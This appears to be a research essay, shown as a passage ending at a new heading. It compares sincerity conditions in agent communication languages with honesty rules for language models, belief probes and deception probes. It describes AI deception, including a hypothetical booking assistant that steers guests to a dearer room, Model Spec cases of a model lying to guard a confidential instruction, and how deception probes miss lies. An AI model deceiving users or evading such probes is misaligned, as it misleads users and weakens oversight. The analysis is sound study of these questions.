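C(x, y, p) means x has a commitment to y that p is true, and xBp means x believes p. G is the group or institution in which the two agents communicate, such as a market. The arrow in the last line means, roughly, that whenever x sends this message, p holds in all similar situations. Singh describes this informally as the sender having reason to know what it says.

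Some senders keep the first commitment but break the third. Avi's report on a rainy day is true, so Avi keeps the first commitment. Avi may still break the third, because a sprinkler would have led to the same report. For the same reason, Avi broke the rule that a sender must know what it says.

The second commitment restates FIPA's sincerity condition, but makes the sender accountable for the belief instead of treating it as a precondition of the act. The belief is still just as hard to observe. Singh wrote that a speaker has a commitment to be sincere even though the listener may be unable to detect insincerity. He distinguished levels of verifiability. Anyone can test the first commitment by challenging the fact. For the third, agents can appeal to an authority within the group, such as an elected leader. The second requires an inference about the sender's beliefs, so Singh concluded that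 the subjective part of the meaning cannot be used in open environments.

So the sincerity commitment, one of Singh's three lines, has the same problem as FIPA's definition, and his tests of compliance rely on the other two. The commitment may still be useful if a court later obtains the seller's code and finds proof of a lie, because the deceived buyer can then point to a duty the seller owed to that buyer in particular.

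Public commitments also make contradictions easier to use as evidence. Suppose a seller informs one buyer in May that a lamp was new on 1 May, and informs another buyer in June that the same lamp was second-hand on that date. Under FIPA's definition, the seller may have been sincere both times and changed its belief in between. But the two statements cannot both be true, so the seller has broken at least one commitment to the truth, and an observer can establish this without assuming anything about its beliefs.

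In Singh's logic, a sender is also committed to whatever follows from its commitments to the same agent. Labrou and Finin had wanted to protect simple agents from liability for inferences they never drew. Singh's logic doesn't protect these agents, but it lets an observer work out what a message commits its sender to without checking whether the sender drew the same inferences.

### A record for each commitment

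Marco Colombetti developed another version, beginning with *A commitment-based approach to agent speech acts and conversations* (2000). He and Nicoletta Fornara brought it close to a program in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (2002), which treats each commitment as a data record with a debtor, a creditor, a content and sometimes a condition. The record also has a state, which changes from active to fulfilled if the content turns out true, or to violated if it turns out false. An agent informs another by creating such a record, and promises by creating one about the future. A request creates only a "precommitment", which the receiver can accept or reject, because one agent cannot commit another. None of these definitions refers to belief, so the sincerity condition disappears.

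The protocol-based semantics of Pitt and Mamdani also removes belief from the public rules, but does so by defining a message by its place in a conversation. Fornara and Colombetti objected that every change to the accepted protocols then changes what the messages mean. A more practical difficulty for buyers is that, if the rules let a seller answer an order with a refusal, a seller can quote a price and then refuse to honour it without breaking the protocol.

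### A price of five dollars

Suppose a buyer and a seller both accept a message log as genuine, and it contains three messages about a lamp. On Monday, the seller informs the buyer that the price will be $5 for one week. On Wednesday, the buyer orders the lamp at that price. A minute later, the seller refuses and informs the buyer that the price is now $8.

Under FIPA's definition, the seller had to believe on Monday that the price would stay at $5 all week. At least two histories fit the log. In one, the seller meant to keep the price, but its supplier raised the cost on Tuesday. In the other, the seller planned from the start to attract buyers with a low quote and then charge more. The seller met the sincerity condition in the first history and violated it in the second, but the log does not show which one happened. *Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments*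 (El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, 2015) describes the same difficulty with a merchant who announces a Monday delivery that never arrives.

Under the commitment definition, Monday's message creates an active commitment that the price is $5 at every moment of the coming week. Fornara and Colombetti assume a "notifier", a component that reports whether a commitment's content is true. If the content must hold throughout a period, the notifier reports "false" the first time it fails, and the commitment becomes violated. The seller sets its own price, so its refusal to sell at $5 shows that the price is no longer $5. The observer can therefore establish a breach from the log, and the verdict is the same in both histories. The seller cannot escape the commitment by withdrawing the quote, because only the creditor can cancel it.

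| Definition of the quote | What it required of the seller | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA's inform | to believe on Monday that the price would last the week | no verdict |
| Singh's commitment to sincerity | the same belief, now owed to the buyer | no verdict |
| Commitment to the truth | a price of $5 all week | a breach on Wednesday |
| Order of messages only | to reply in a way the protocol allows | no breach, if sellers may refuse orders |

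Singh allowed for "metacommitments", which are commitments about other commitments. For example, a market could require any seller that breaks a quote to pay the buyer the difference, here $3. An observer could then check that payment as well.

The verdict depends heavily on the wording of the quote. If the seller had written only that the price *is* $5, the commitment would have concerned only Monday morning. The seller would have fulfilled it at once, and Wednesday's refusal would not violate it. If the seller had instead promised to deliver the lamp by Friday, provided the buyer paid $5 by Thursday, the observer would also need records of payment and delivery. Wednesday's refusal would not yet be a breach, because the seller could still deliver. If the buyer believed the refusal and kept the $5, the condition would fail and the commitment would lapse without a violation. A seller could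 exploit this by refusing early, so designers would have to add a rule, for example that a refusal itself counts as a breach.

Under the commitment definition, a buyer who wants compensation doesn't need to check the seller's beliefs. But a buyer deciding whether to deal with the seller again would like to know if the quote was a trick, and the log doesn't show that under either definition.

### Beliefs on the public record

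Some researchers kept mental terms because planning programs already reason with them and much existing work uses them, but they changed what the terms describe.

Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, defined messages by the beliefs that agents have publicly expressed. They call a statement "grounded" for a group when the members have expressed it and established it among themselves, and write this G_I p for a group I. For a single agent i, G_i p is ordinary belief. If i informs the group that p, the result is:

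```
G_I G_i p
```

Once agent i asserts p, it is on the group's record that i believes p, even if i is lying, because an insincere speaker still expresses a belief. Gaudou and colleagues connect this with a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because the first half expresses a belief that the second half denies.

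Their example has three agents, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 in confidence that agent 2 is not. Later agent 2 joins the conversation, and agent 0 tells both of them that agent 2 is smart. With s for "agent 2 is smart", the logic describes all this without contradiction:

```
G_0 s                    agent 0's private belief
G_{0,1} G_0 ¬s           on record between agents 0 and 1
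G_{0,1,2} G_0 s          on record among all three
```

Gaudou and colleagues redefine FIPA's inform by replacing its private preconditions with public ones. For instance, the relevance condition becomes that neither the sender nor the addressees have already expressed belief in the content. Anyone who has followed the conversation can check this, whereas FIPA's version depended on what the sender believed about the receiver. The receiver may infer only that the sender has expressed a belief, not that the sender holds it, which is a weaker and safer inference than under FIPA's property 5.

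The same three researchers and Matthias Nickles extended the idea in *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* (2006) and called the result "fully verifiable". That description is fair, but much of what an observer can now verify is which messages agents sent. In the lamp example, Monday's message puts on record that the seller believes the price will stay at $5, and Wednesday's message puts on record that the seller believes it is $8. The logic does not allow a group to have both beliefs on record for one agent at once, so the later message would have to replace the earlier one. Gaudou and colleagues deliberately leave open what a message obliges an agent to do. The record therefore shows that the seller changed its public position, but a buyer who wants the lamp for $5 still needs a rule that makes the change a breach.

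### Beliefs that belong to a role

Guido Boella and three colleagues attributed beliefs and goals to the roles that agents play, in a chapter of *Agent Communication II* (2006), edited by Dignum, van Eijk and Flores. When a program acts as seller and sends an inform, the role of seller acquires the belief, whether or not the program has it. Each role knows everything that the other roles believe and want, because all of it comes from messages that both sides have seen. Sincerity then becomes a relation between a role and its player:

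```
B(i, p)  ∧  i = x:r  ∧  sincere(x, r)   →   B(x, p)
```

Here i is role r as agent x plays it. The formula means that a sincere player believes whatever its role believes. The rules of the dialogue require x only to keep its role consistent, not to be sincere. Boella and colleagues point out that even a liar must stay consistent with what it has already said. They illustrate the gap between role and player with a class whose teacher explains Darwinism. The pupils accept it publicly, as their role demands, but some may privately reject it on religious grounds.

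With this approach, developers can reuse logics and software written for FIPA's definitions. Boella and colleagues also translated Fornara and Colombetti's commitments into it. In their translation, a commitment is violated when the creditor's role still has the action as a goal and believes that the debtor has not done it. But a role acquires a belief as soon as its player sends an inform, so a dishonest buyer could put an honest seller in breach by announcing that the lamp never came, unless the delivery was already on record. Making every mental term public ensures that observers agree about the state of the dialogue, but this state may differ from what happened.

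### The liar who breaks no rule

The honest Avi and the deceptive Dov both break a commitment to the truth on the day of the sprinkler and keep it on the other days, so the commitment does not distinguish between them. This is similar to strict liability in law, under which a shop that sells spoiled food must pay whether or not it knew the food was spoiled.

A careful liar can even comply fully, as Dov does if it reports only that its gauge is wet. A liar may also assert something it believes is false but that happens to be true. It then breaks Singh's commitment to sincerity, which nobody can test, but none of Fornara and Colombetti's rules. Under the role-based approach, a liar only has to stay consistent with what it has already said.

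Someone who favours commitments can reply that a liar of this sort does little damage, because an agent that honours every quote, booking and delivery date gives its customers what they paid for, whatever it believes. This is convincing as long as the commitments cover everything the customers rely on. Customers can extend that coverage by asking more questions. If someone asks Dov whether its radar also shows rain, Dov has to refuse to answer, tell the truth or take on a commitment that it will break. But customers can only ask this if they know about the radar.

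### Breaches that nobody sees

A seller may inform a buyer that the paint on a lamp contains no lead. The commitment is public, but an observer needs a laboratory to find out whether the seller has kept it. Fornara and Colombetti leave this check to the notifier and do not explain how the notifier gets the facts.

Under Fornara and Colombetti's rules, some hidden breaches are even recorded as fulfilled commitments. Suppose the seller promises not to pass on the buyer's address for a year, but secretly sells it in March. The content must hold throughout the year, so the notifier is supposed to report "false" in March. If it has no information about the sale, it will report "true" when the year ends, and the seller's commitment will become fulfilled. The rules also specify that a content, once true or false, can never change again, so the record cannot be corrected if the buyer discovers the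 sale a month after the year ends.

Commitments still have an advantage here. Checking a belief poses problems of both access and attribution, but checking paint for lead poses only a problem of access. Chemists agree on what lead is, and the seller cannot change the result of a laboratory test by reinterpreting one of its own variables.

The market could also require sellers to back up what they say. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe held that someone who asserts a statement undertakes to defend it if challenged. A market could, for example, give a challenged seller three days to produce a laboratory certificate, and an observer could check the log to see whether it arrived in time. Jones and Parent (2007), in *A Convention-based Approach to Agent Communication Languages*, object that people can assert things they are unable to defend. This is an objection to Walton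 and Krabbe's account of what assertion is, but a market can still impose such a duty as a rule. The buyer then has to trust the laboratory.

A breach that leaves traces in messages may still go unnoticed, because the traces lie in different logs. If a hotel's agent promises its last room to two travellers, each traveller sees only one commitment, and neither sees a contradiction until both arrive. In the example of the three agents, agent 1 can notice that agent 0 has said opposite things only because it took part in both conversations. El Menshawy and colleagues count it among the advantages of commitments that the pair of agents concerned can access them, but detecting a breach sometimes requires access to the commitments of more than one pair. An observer could listen to all the traffic, but Gery Gutnik and Gal Kaminka, whose work appears in the same volume as the chapter on roles, considered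 that too resource-intensive to be practical and studied how to choose which conversations to overhear.

### What kind of duty is a commitment?

Jones and Parent also question whether commitments can explain what it is to inform somebody. They distinguish rules that create an activity, like the rules of a game, from rules that regulate an existing activity, like traffic regulations. They argue that a duty to tell the truth regulates assertion and helps to keep it useful, but that a signal must have a conventional meaning before anyone can use it honestly or deceitfully. They also ask to whom a speaker would owe such a duty, since some listeners do not care whether the speaker is sincere, and a spokesman's employers may have instructed him to deceive.

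Mario Verdicchio and Colombetti reply that an agent committed to a statement is just in a state that counts as fulfilled if the statement proves true, violated if it proves false, and pending until then. They do not mean that the agent has an obligation. The rules that connect messages to these states are conventions that create the activity. Jones and Parent answer that "violation" is then the wrong word, because a false message only shows that the signalling system has fallen short of its ideal state, in which every signal is true. They compare it to meat that ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven but is still raw.

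The two sides agree on nearly everything an observer would check. Both attach a truth condition to the message, and neither requires the sender to be sincere for the message to count as an assertion. The difference matters more to the buyer of the lamp. A state like that of raw meat creates no duty to compensate anyone. If a commitment is only a state of this kind, the log still shows that Monday's statement was false, but the market needs a separate rule before the seller owes the buyer $3.

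### Why believe a sender that has committed itself?

FIPA's definitions let a receiver infer the sender's beliefs and goals from a message, but commitments on their own do not. *Combining mental attitudes and public facts in an ACL semantics* lists as a drawback that commitments are "completely unrelated to the agents' reasoning", and therefore combines a logic of belief and intention with one of public facts. Boella and colleagues likewise find that the social commitment approach does not explain how a commitment affects what an individual agent does. One can add an obligation for agents to keep their commitments, but then somebody has to enforce it.

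Enforcement can give a receiver a reason to believe. Let g be what a seller gains from a false quote, d the probability that someone detects the breach, and F the fine. A seller that cares only about money profits on average from false quotes when

```
g > d · F
```

If the seller gains $3 on each lamp and one breach in ten is detected, the fine must be at least $30 to remove the profit. A buyer who knows that the market imposes such a fine has some reason to trust the quote. This inference, like the one about the agent that carried an umbrella, depends on assumptions about what the other side wants. The seller's owner must mind paying the fine and be unable to avoid it by leaving the market and returning under a new name. The observer in the umbrella example had to guess how much the agent disliked getting wet, but a market can set the fine and demand a deposit in advance.

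Fines work poorly for statements that nobody can check, because d is then close to zero. The receiver has to rely on trust instead, which Jones and Parent divide into two kinds. A receiver that trusts a sender's reliability concludes that the message is true, and one that trusts its sincerity concludes that the sender believes it. A receiver can have either kind without the other. For example, it may know that the sender's source is excellent even though the sender doubts that source. It can then accept the message without believing that the sender is sincere.

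When a hotel's agent passes on an entry from a well-kept booking database, the traveller can usually rely on the database and has little need to know what the agent believes. But if the agent recommends one of two rooms as the quieter based on its own assessment of many small pieces of evidence, the traveller has no separate source to trust. Even an excellent assessment helps the traveller only if the agent reports it honestly.

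## What would count as a language model believing what it says?

Developers of language models are again publishing sincerity conditions. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and act for a user. The hotel's agent that recommends the quieter of two rooms could well be one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the conduct the company wants from its model Claude, including standards of honesty "substantially higher" than many standard ones, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

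OpenAI's document of this kind is the Model Spec, and the company announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency in this version mean being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has a rule headed "Do not lie". By default, the model must not make "intentionally untrue statements" or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

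A speaker can make an intentionally untrue statement only if it believes the statement is untrue. OpenAI's rule therefore depends on the speaker's beliefs, as FIPA's did.

### An old condition in looser words

OpenAI's 2025 rule is in one respect less demanding than FIPA's precondition for inform. An agent that reports rain with no idea about the weather violates FIPA's precondition, because it does not believe its report. But it does not clearly lie in OpenAI's sense, because it does not believe the report is untrue.

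OpenAI has a separate guideline for guesses. It ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Anyone who knows the facts can apply this ranking without knowing what the model believes, much as an observer can check the commitment to the truth that Singh describes.

OpenAI requires more than FIPA in another respect. On the day of the sprinkler, Dov could satisfy FIPA by reporting only that its gauge was wet, but OpenAI would call this a lie of omission if Dov deliberately didn't mention its radar.

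OpenAI also says what a model should do with confidential information, which FIPA left aside. If a model cannot give a good answer without revealing a secret, it should refuse, and if even a refusal would reveal the secret, it may lie. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model has a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". A user who suspects this quotes part of the instruction and demands a yes or no answer on whether the model has seen it recently. OpenAI accepts the answer "NO". Explicit instructions from a developer or user can also override the rule against lying. A receiver therefore needs to know the model's instructions, which are often hidden, before it can infer that the model believes what it asserts. FIPA's property 5 would allow that inference from the assertion alone.

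It may not even be clear that a language model's sentence is an assertion, because it has no label like the word "inform" in a FIPA message. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article. The model may supply them, because it isn't lying to a user who has no reasonable expectation of truth.

OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Unlike FIPA, OpenAI publishes compliance scores, and its later GPT-5 models reached the mid-to-high 80s overall. But a grader who sees only a model's answers cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake any better than the observer who had only Avi's and Dov's messages.

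### What the developer can see

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model's activations are the numbers it computes along the way, and its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer calculates.

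Software sets the model's weights during training; no programmer chooses them. It repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. Later, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce answers like those they rated highly.

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe researchers as having "perfect low-level access" to such a model. They can read every activation, change one and see how the output changes. They can also reset the model so it answers each question with no memory of the previous one. This solves most of the access problem for the developer, but it doesn't help a traveller who receives only text from the developer's computers. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can inspect them too, but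 the traveller still cannot tell whether the hotel is running that model.

An AgentSpeak agent stores its beliefs in a list, with entries such as "raining". A language model has no such list, so everyone still faces the problem of attributing beliefs to it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) grants that we can know nearly everything about the computation inside a model. But he thinks we have nothing close to a complete theory of which beliefs, if any, that computation amounts to.

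| | Agent under FIPA's standard | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the sincerity condition | a standards body, for agents from many makers | the developer, for its own models |
| Who can inspect the internal states | the vendor | the developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Who decided what the internal states stand for | the programmer | nobody |
| What identifies a belief | no rule | several proposals, none generally accepted |
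| How a receiver recognises an assertion | the message is labelled | from context |

The entries on a model's internal states and beliefs are based on Chalmers and on Herrmann and Levinstein. They write about language models, not FIPA, so the comparison with Singh's and Wooldridge's accounts is an inference.

Singh's worry that a designer could make a program comply by editing its manual is less serious for language models. If a developer says that a certain pattern of activations is its model's belief about noise, the claim is a hypothesis about something the developer did not design, and other researchers with access to the model can test it.

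### Answers that survive rewording and reward

Suppose a hotel's booking assistant is a language model that has read the floor plan and several hundred guest reviews. It tells a traveller that room 12 is quieter than room 7. Room 12 also costs more. Does the assistant believe what it said?

The simplest test is to ask the question again with a different wording or context. We could ask whether room 7 is the noisier one, tell the assistant that the hotel wants to fill room 7 this week, or pose as a hotel inspector. Chalmers suggests that when a model consistently gives the same answer, this points to a belief, whether true or false. If its answer depends on the wording, it has no stable belief. He compares such cases to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people.

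Users can run this test without seeing inside the model. They can apply the standard in OpenAI's 2025 rules that the facts in an answer should not vary with how the user phrases an objective question. But an assistant that always favours the expensive room also gives stable answers. A changed answer is not always a bad sign either, because a model that believed room 12 was quieter should reconsider if the traveller mentions that room 7 now has double glazing.

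With people, economists can do better by paying for accuracy. Someone announces a probability x that a statement is true, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If the person's real degree of belief is p, the payment they expect is:

```
p·(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)·(1 − x²)  =  1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²
```

Only the last term depends on x, and it is smallest when x equals p. A person who is 70 per cent sure expects to earn 79 cents by honestly saying so and only 70 cents by claiming certainty.

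Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this fails for a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it. In 2024 they also thought that models behaved in too few ways for observers to infer their beliefs from behavior alone. Models now take more consequential actions, as OpenAI noted when it announced the new Spec, so there is more behavior to study, but an observer still has to know what the model is trying to achieve.

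### Four requirements for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation of truth. They mean an internal marking of a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, that the model uses to work out what to output. Researchers search for one with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations without access to the text that produced them. What the probe finds counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements.

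**Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise true beliefs could not help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers can test this only where they know the answer, so they would use statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" rather than the claim about the two rooms. Many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, also separate the true statements on such a list from the false ones. A probe that seems to detect the assistant's belief about noise might therefore be detecting what a typical guest review would say.

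Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. That standard would be fairer to a booking assistant whose hotel had given it fake reviews. They chose accuracy instead because it is much easier to test, and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success.

**Coherence.** The representation should respect logic and probability, and should not change when we rephrase a sentence. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to "room 12 is quieter than room 7", it should assign about 0.8 to "room 7 is noisier than room 12" and about 0.2 to the denial of either. It should assign no more than 0.8 to the claim that room 12 is quieter and breakfast starts at seven. Researchers can check all this without knowing whether the claims are true. But coherence is not enough to establish belief, because the claims that follow from the hotel's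 brochure are also coherent if the brochure does not contradict itself.

**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading work for cities, numbers and hotel rooms. Otherwise, researchers could not calibrate a probe on settled facts and then use it on an unsettled question. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity, even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. They call this requirement pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation for an inspector to read.

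**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to output. In one of their examples, a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. It first picks the umbrella. Researchers then alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" to make it closer to one of a false statement. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. For the booking assistant, they could do the same with "room 12 is quieter than room 7" and ask where to put a guest who sleeps badly. If the assistant switched from room 12 to room 7, that would be evidence that it uses the representation.

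This last requirement excludes the kind of entry that the owner added to Dov's belief base only so that Dov would count as sincere. It is also the hardest to test, because researchers do not know the model's goals. An assistant that wants to fill its noisiest room does better with true beliefs about the rooms, just as an honest one does. Evidence of use can therefore show that the assistant has a belief about the rooms, but to judge its sincerity we still have to compare that belief with what it told the traveller.

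All four requirements come in degrees, but FIPA's sincerity condition is either met or not. Suppose the probe is sound and reads 0.8 for the claim about room 12. In FIPA's terms, the assistant is only uncertain of the claim and may not inform anyone of it. To comply, the assistant would have to say that room 12 is *probably* quieter. Few people would call it a lie to leave out "probably", so a standard for language models would need to state how much confidence a plain assertion requires.

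### A log of what a model thinks

Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. He wants to explain a model in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. His long-term goal is a "thought logging" system, which would take the computational facts about a model and list its attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A dishonest booking assistant might produce this:

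```
Judge (0.8):  room 7 is quieter than room 12
Goal:         the guest books room 12
Action:       tell the guest that room 12 is quieter
```

If we could trust such a log, it would settle whether the model is sincere, but it would have to record more than which concepts are active. When "quiet" and "room 12" are both active, the model may judge that the room is quiet, want the guest to think so, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Its statement that the room is quiet would be sincere only in the first case.

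Philosophers have two main ideas about what gives an internal state its content. One is that a state represents quiet rooms if it carries information about them, meaning roughly that it tends to occur when a room is quiet. The other is that it represents quiet rooms if the system uses it that way, for example to assign rooms to light sleepers. Chalmers thinks that the first idea works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the second often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly combine them. A complete theory of this kind would supply the function from a program's states to its beliefs, which Wooldridge's framework calls S.

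Several limits on the project resemble earlier ones. A model that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a full log would be infinite. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the active or most important attitudes. Turing's result about programs that may never halt could make some facts about a model impossible to determine. On the most popular theories, what a state is about also depends partly on the system's surroundings. The assistant's internal state may not be enough to determine which hotel's room 12 it has in mind, so the verifier needs facts about the environment, as it does under Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

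### Lies, mistakes and guesses

If researchers find a representation that meets the requirements, they can classify the statement "room 12 is quieter than room 7" by comparing it with the representation and with the facts. The table omits FIPA's relevance condition.

| Room the model represents as quieter | Room that is quieter | The statement is | FIPA's sincerity condition | OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying |
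|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | sincere and true | met | met |
| 12 | 7 | an honest mistake | met | met |
| 7 | 7 | a lie | broken | broken |
| 7 | 12 | insincere, but true by luck | broken | unclear, as the statement is not untrue |
| neither | either | a guess | broken | no lie, but the model should express uncertainty |

The traveller hears the same false sentence whether the assistant is mistaken or lying. A probe has to distinguish the two cases, but it may fail if researchers trained it on sentences they had sorted into true and false themselves, because it might have learned to detect truth instead of belief. If the assistant honestly but wrongly took room 12 to be quieter, the probe would then indicate room 7, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the model was lying. To rule this out, they need cases in which they are confident that the model is sincere and wrong. Herrmann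 and Levinstein propose establishing a method on true beliefs first and extending it to false ones later.

A model can also make a mistake without holding a false belief. Chalmers distinguishes active judgments, which a network would encode in its activations, from beliefs that lie dormant in its weights, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. An assistant might have learned in training that this hotel has a bar under room 12 but fail to use this when it answers. FIPA's idealised logic doesn't allow for such a lapse. Calling it a lie seems unfair, so a sincerity condition for language models should probably concern what is active when the model speaks.

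### Does a language model believe anything?

Some researchers think the search for beliefs in language models is misguided. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's remark that a bare-bones language model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because it fundamentally only predicts sequences. Others argue that models lack understanding, or that beliefs require a mind or consciousness.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument confuses what a system is for with how it works. Natural selection favours organisms for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, yet people track the truth in many matters because it helps them survive. In the same way, a model might track the truth because this helps it predict text. The reply shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this limit, and say that speaking of a model's beliefs would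 probably not be very useful if no representation meets their requirements.

The objection about minds is harder to answer by experiment, but Chalmers offers a way to avoid it. Even a thermostat in some sense represents the temperature and has a goal, though few people would say it has a mind. He proposes studying "generalized" attitudes, which require no more than this. Such attitudes are enough for a sincerity condition in FIPA's style, since FIPA was willing to attribute beliefs to a ten-line Java program. We could then say that the assistant's statement conflicts with its own representation of the rooms, and leave open whether it is to blame for lying.

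Others hold that a belief is just part of a useful way to predict behaviour. This approach, called the intentional stance, has a good record, since people understood one another through beliefs and desires for thousands of years without looking into anyone's brain. If the assistant tells everyone that room 12 is quieter but gives room 7 to every guest who complains of poor sleep, we predict its behaviour best by supposing that it thinks room 7 is quieter and is lying. On this view, if everything it would ever do fits its statement, there is nothing more to find out about whether it believes what it said.

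But as with the umbrella, the same conduct fits more than one belief. An assistant that sends light sleepers to room 12 may think the room is quiet and want them to rest, or think it is noisy and want them to suffer. We can't rule out the second explanation by assuming the assistant means well, because that is part of what a sincerity check is meant to test.

It may also matter who is speaking. A network trained on novels and forum posts has learned to continue the words of people who are wrong, and one might say that a character it plays has beliefs the network lacks. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a developer tells the model to be a bot called Fred and to deny knowing whether it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks, the model answers, as Fred, that it isn't sure. OpenAI's heading for the example describes this as a lie to the user that the developer has ordered, so the company takes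 the speaker to be the assistant behind Fred, even though Fred, as a character, may be sincere. Boella and colleagues made the same distinction between a role and its player.

The assistant behind Fred may itself be a character that the network has learned to play. Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", which describes a character more naturally than a set of weights. KIberblick notes that OpenAI calls its model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" in the new Model Spec, but the change of name does not settle whether the character or the network has to be honest.

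If a character believes whatever it says, it can never lie, and the sincerity condition rules nothing out. Anyone who attributes beliefs to the character must therefore use evidence beyond the statement in question, such as its other statements and its actions. Even then, a condition that applies only to the character doesn't prevent the system behind it from deceiving people. A hotel could put an honest AgentSpeak agent in front of a dishonest booking program. Similarly, a network could play an honest character that recommends room 12 as the quieter room, while the network's own activations represent room 7 as quieter. The traveller would be misled even though the character was sincere.

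## Can measurements inside a language model show whether it is sincere?

Developers can use a probe to look for conflicts between a model's statements and its activations. A truth probe separates true statements from false ones, and a deception probe separates honest answers from deceptive ones. Researchers build both in the same way.

### Building a probe

For a deception probe, the work goes as follows:

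1. Researchers collect answers with the label "honest" or "deceptive". They often get them by telling the model to answer truthfully in one set of conversations and to lie in another.
2. They run the model on each answer and record its activations at one layer, which gives a list x of several thousand numbers.
3. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score in the formula below is close to 1 for deceptive answers and close to 0 for honest ones.
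4. They set a threshold for raising an alarm, for example the score that only 1 per cent of a fresh batch of honest answers exceeds.
5. They test the probe on answers that played no part in the fitting, preferably about other subjects and with other reasons to lie.

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))
```

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and fitting the probe gave weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. For an answer with activations 2 and 1, w·x + b is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the score is 0.88. For an answer with activations 1 and 2, w·x + b is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and the score is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe would flag only the first answer.

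Researchers often summarise a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Another common measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of lies the probe flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing also gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

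Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They fitted it to a model they had instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested it in scenarios where the model deceived people without being told to, for example about insider trading. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe using the activations after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

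Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026) and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers.

### A thousand false alarms

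When lies are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. A probe that catches 73.2 per cent of lies flags about 73 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 999. Only 73 of its 1,072 alarms, about 7 per cent, are correct.

In general, if r is the share of answers that are lies, t the share of lies that the probe catches and f the share of honest answers that it flags, then

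```
P(lie, given an alarm)  =  r·t / ( r·t + (1 − r)·f )
```

Catching every lie would barely help, because only 100 of 1,099 alarms (9 per cent) would be correct. Reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 honest answers would help far more, leaving about 10 false alarms and 73 correct ones. Researchers usually test probes on sets with many lies, which makes the probes look much better. If one answer in ten were a lie, 89 per cent of this probe's alarms would be correct even at its original false-alarm rate.

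A developer could still use the weaker probe to pick a thousand answers for closer inspection, but a single alarm would not justify a traveller in accusing the hotel's assistant of lying.

### Probes that read something else

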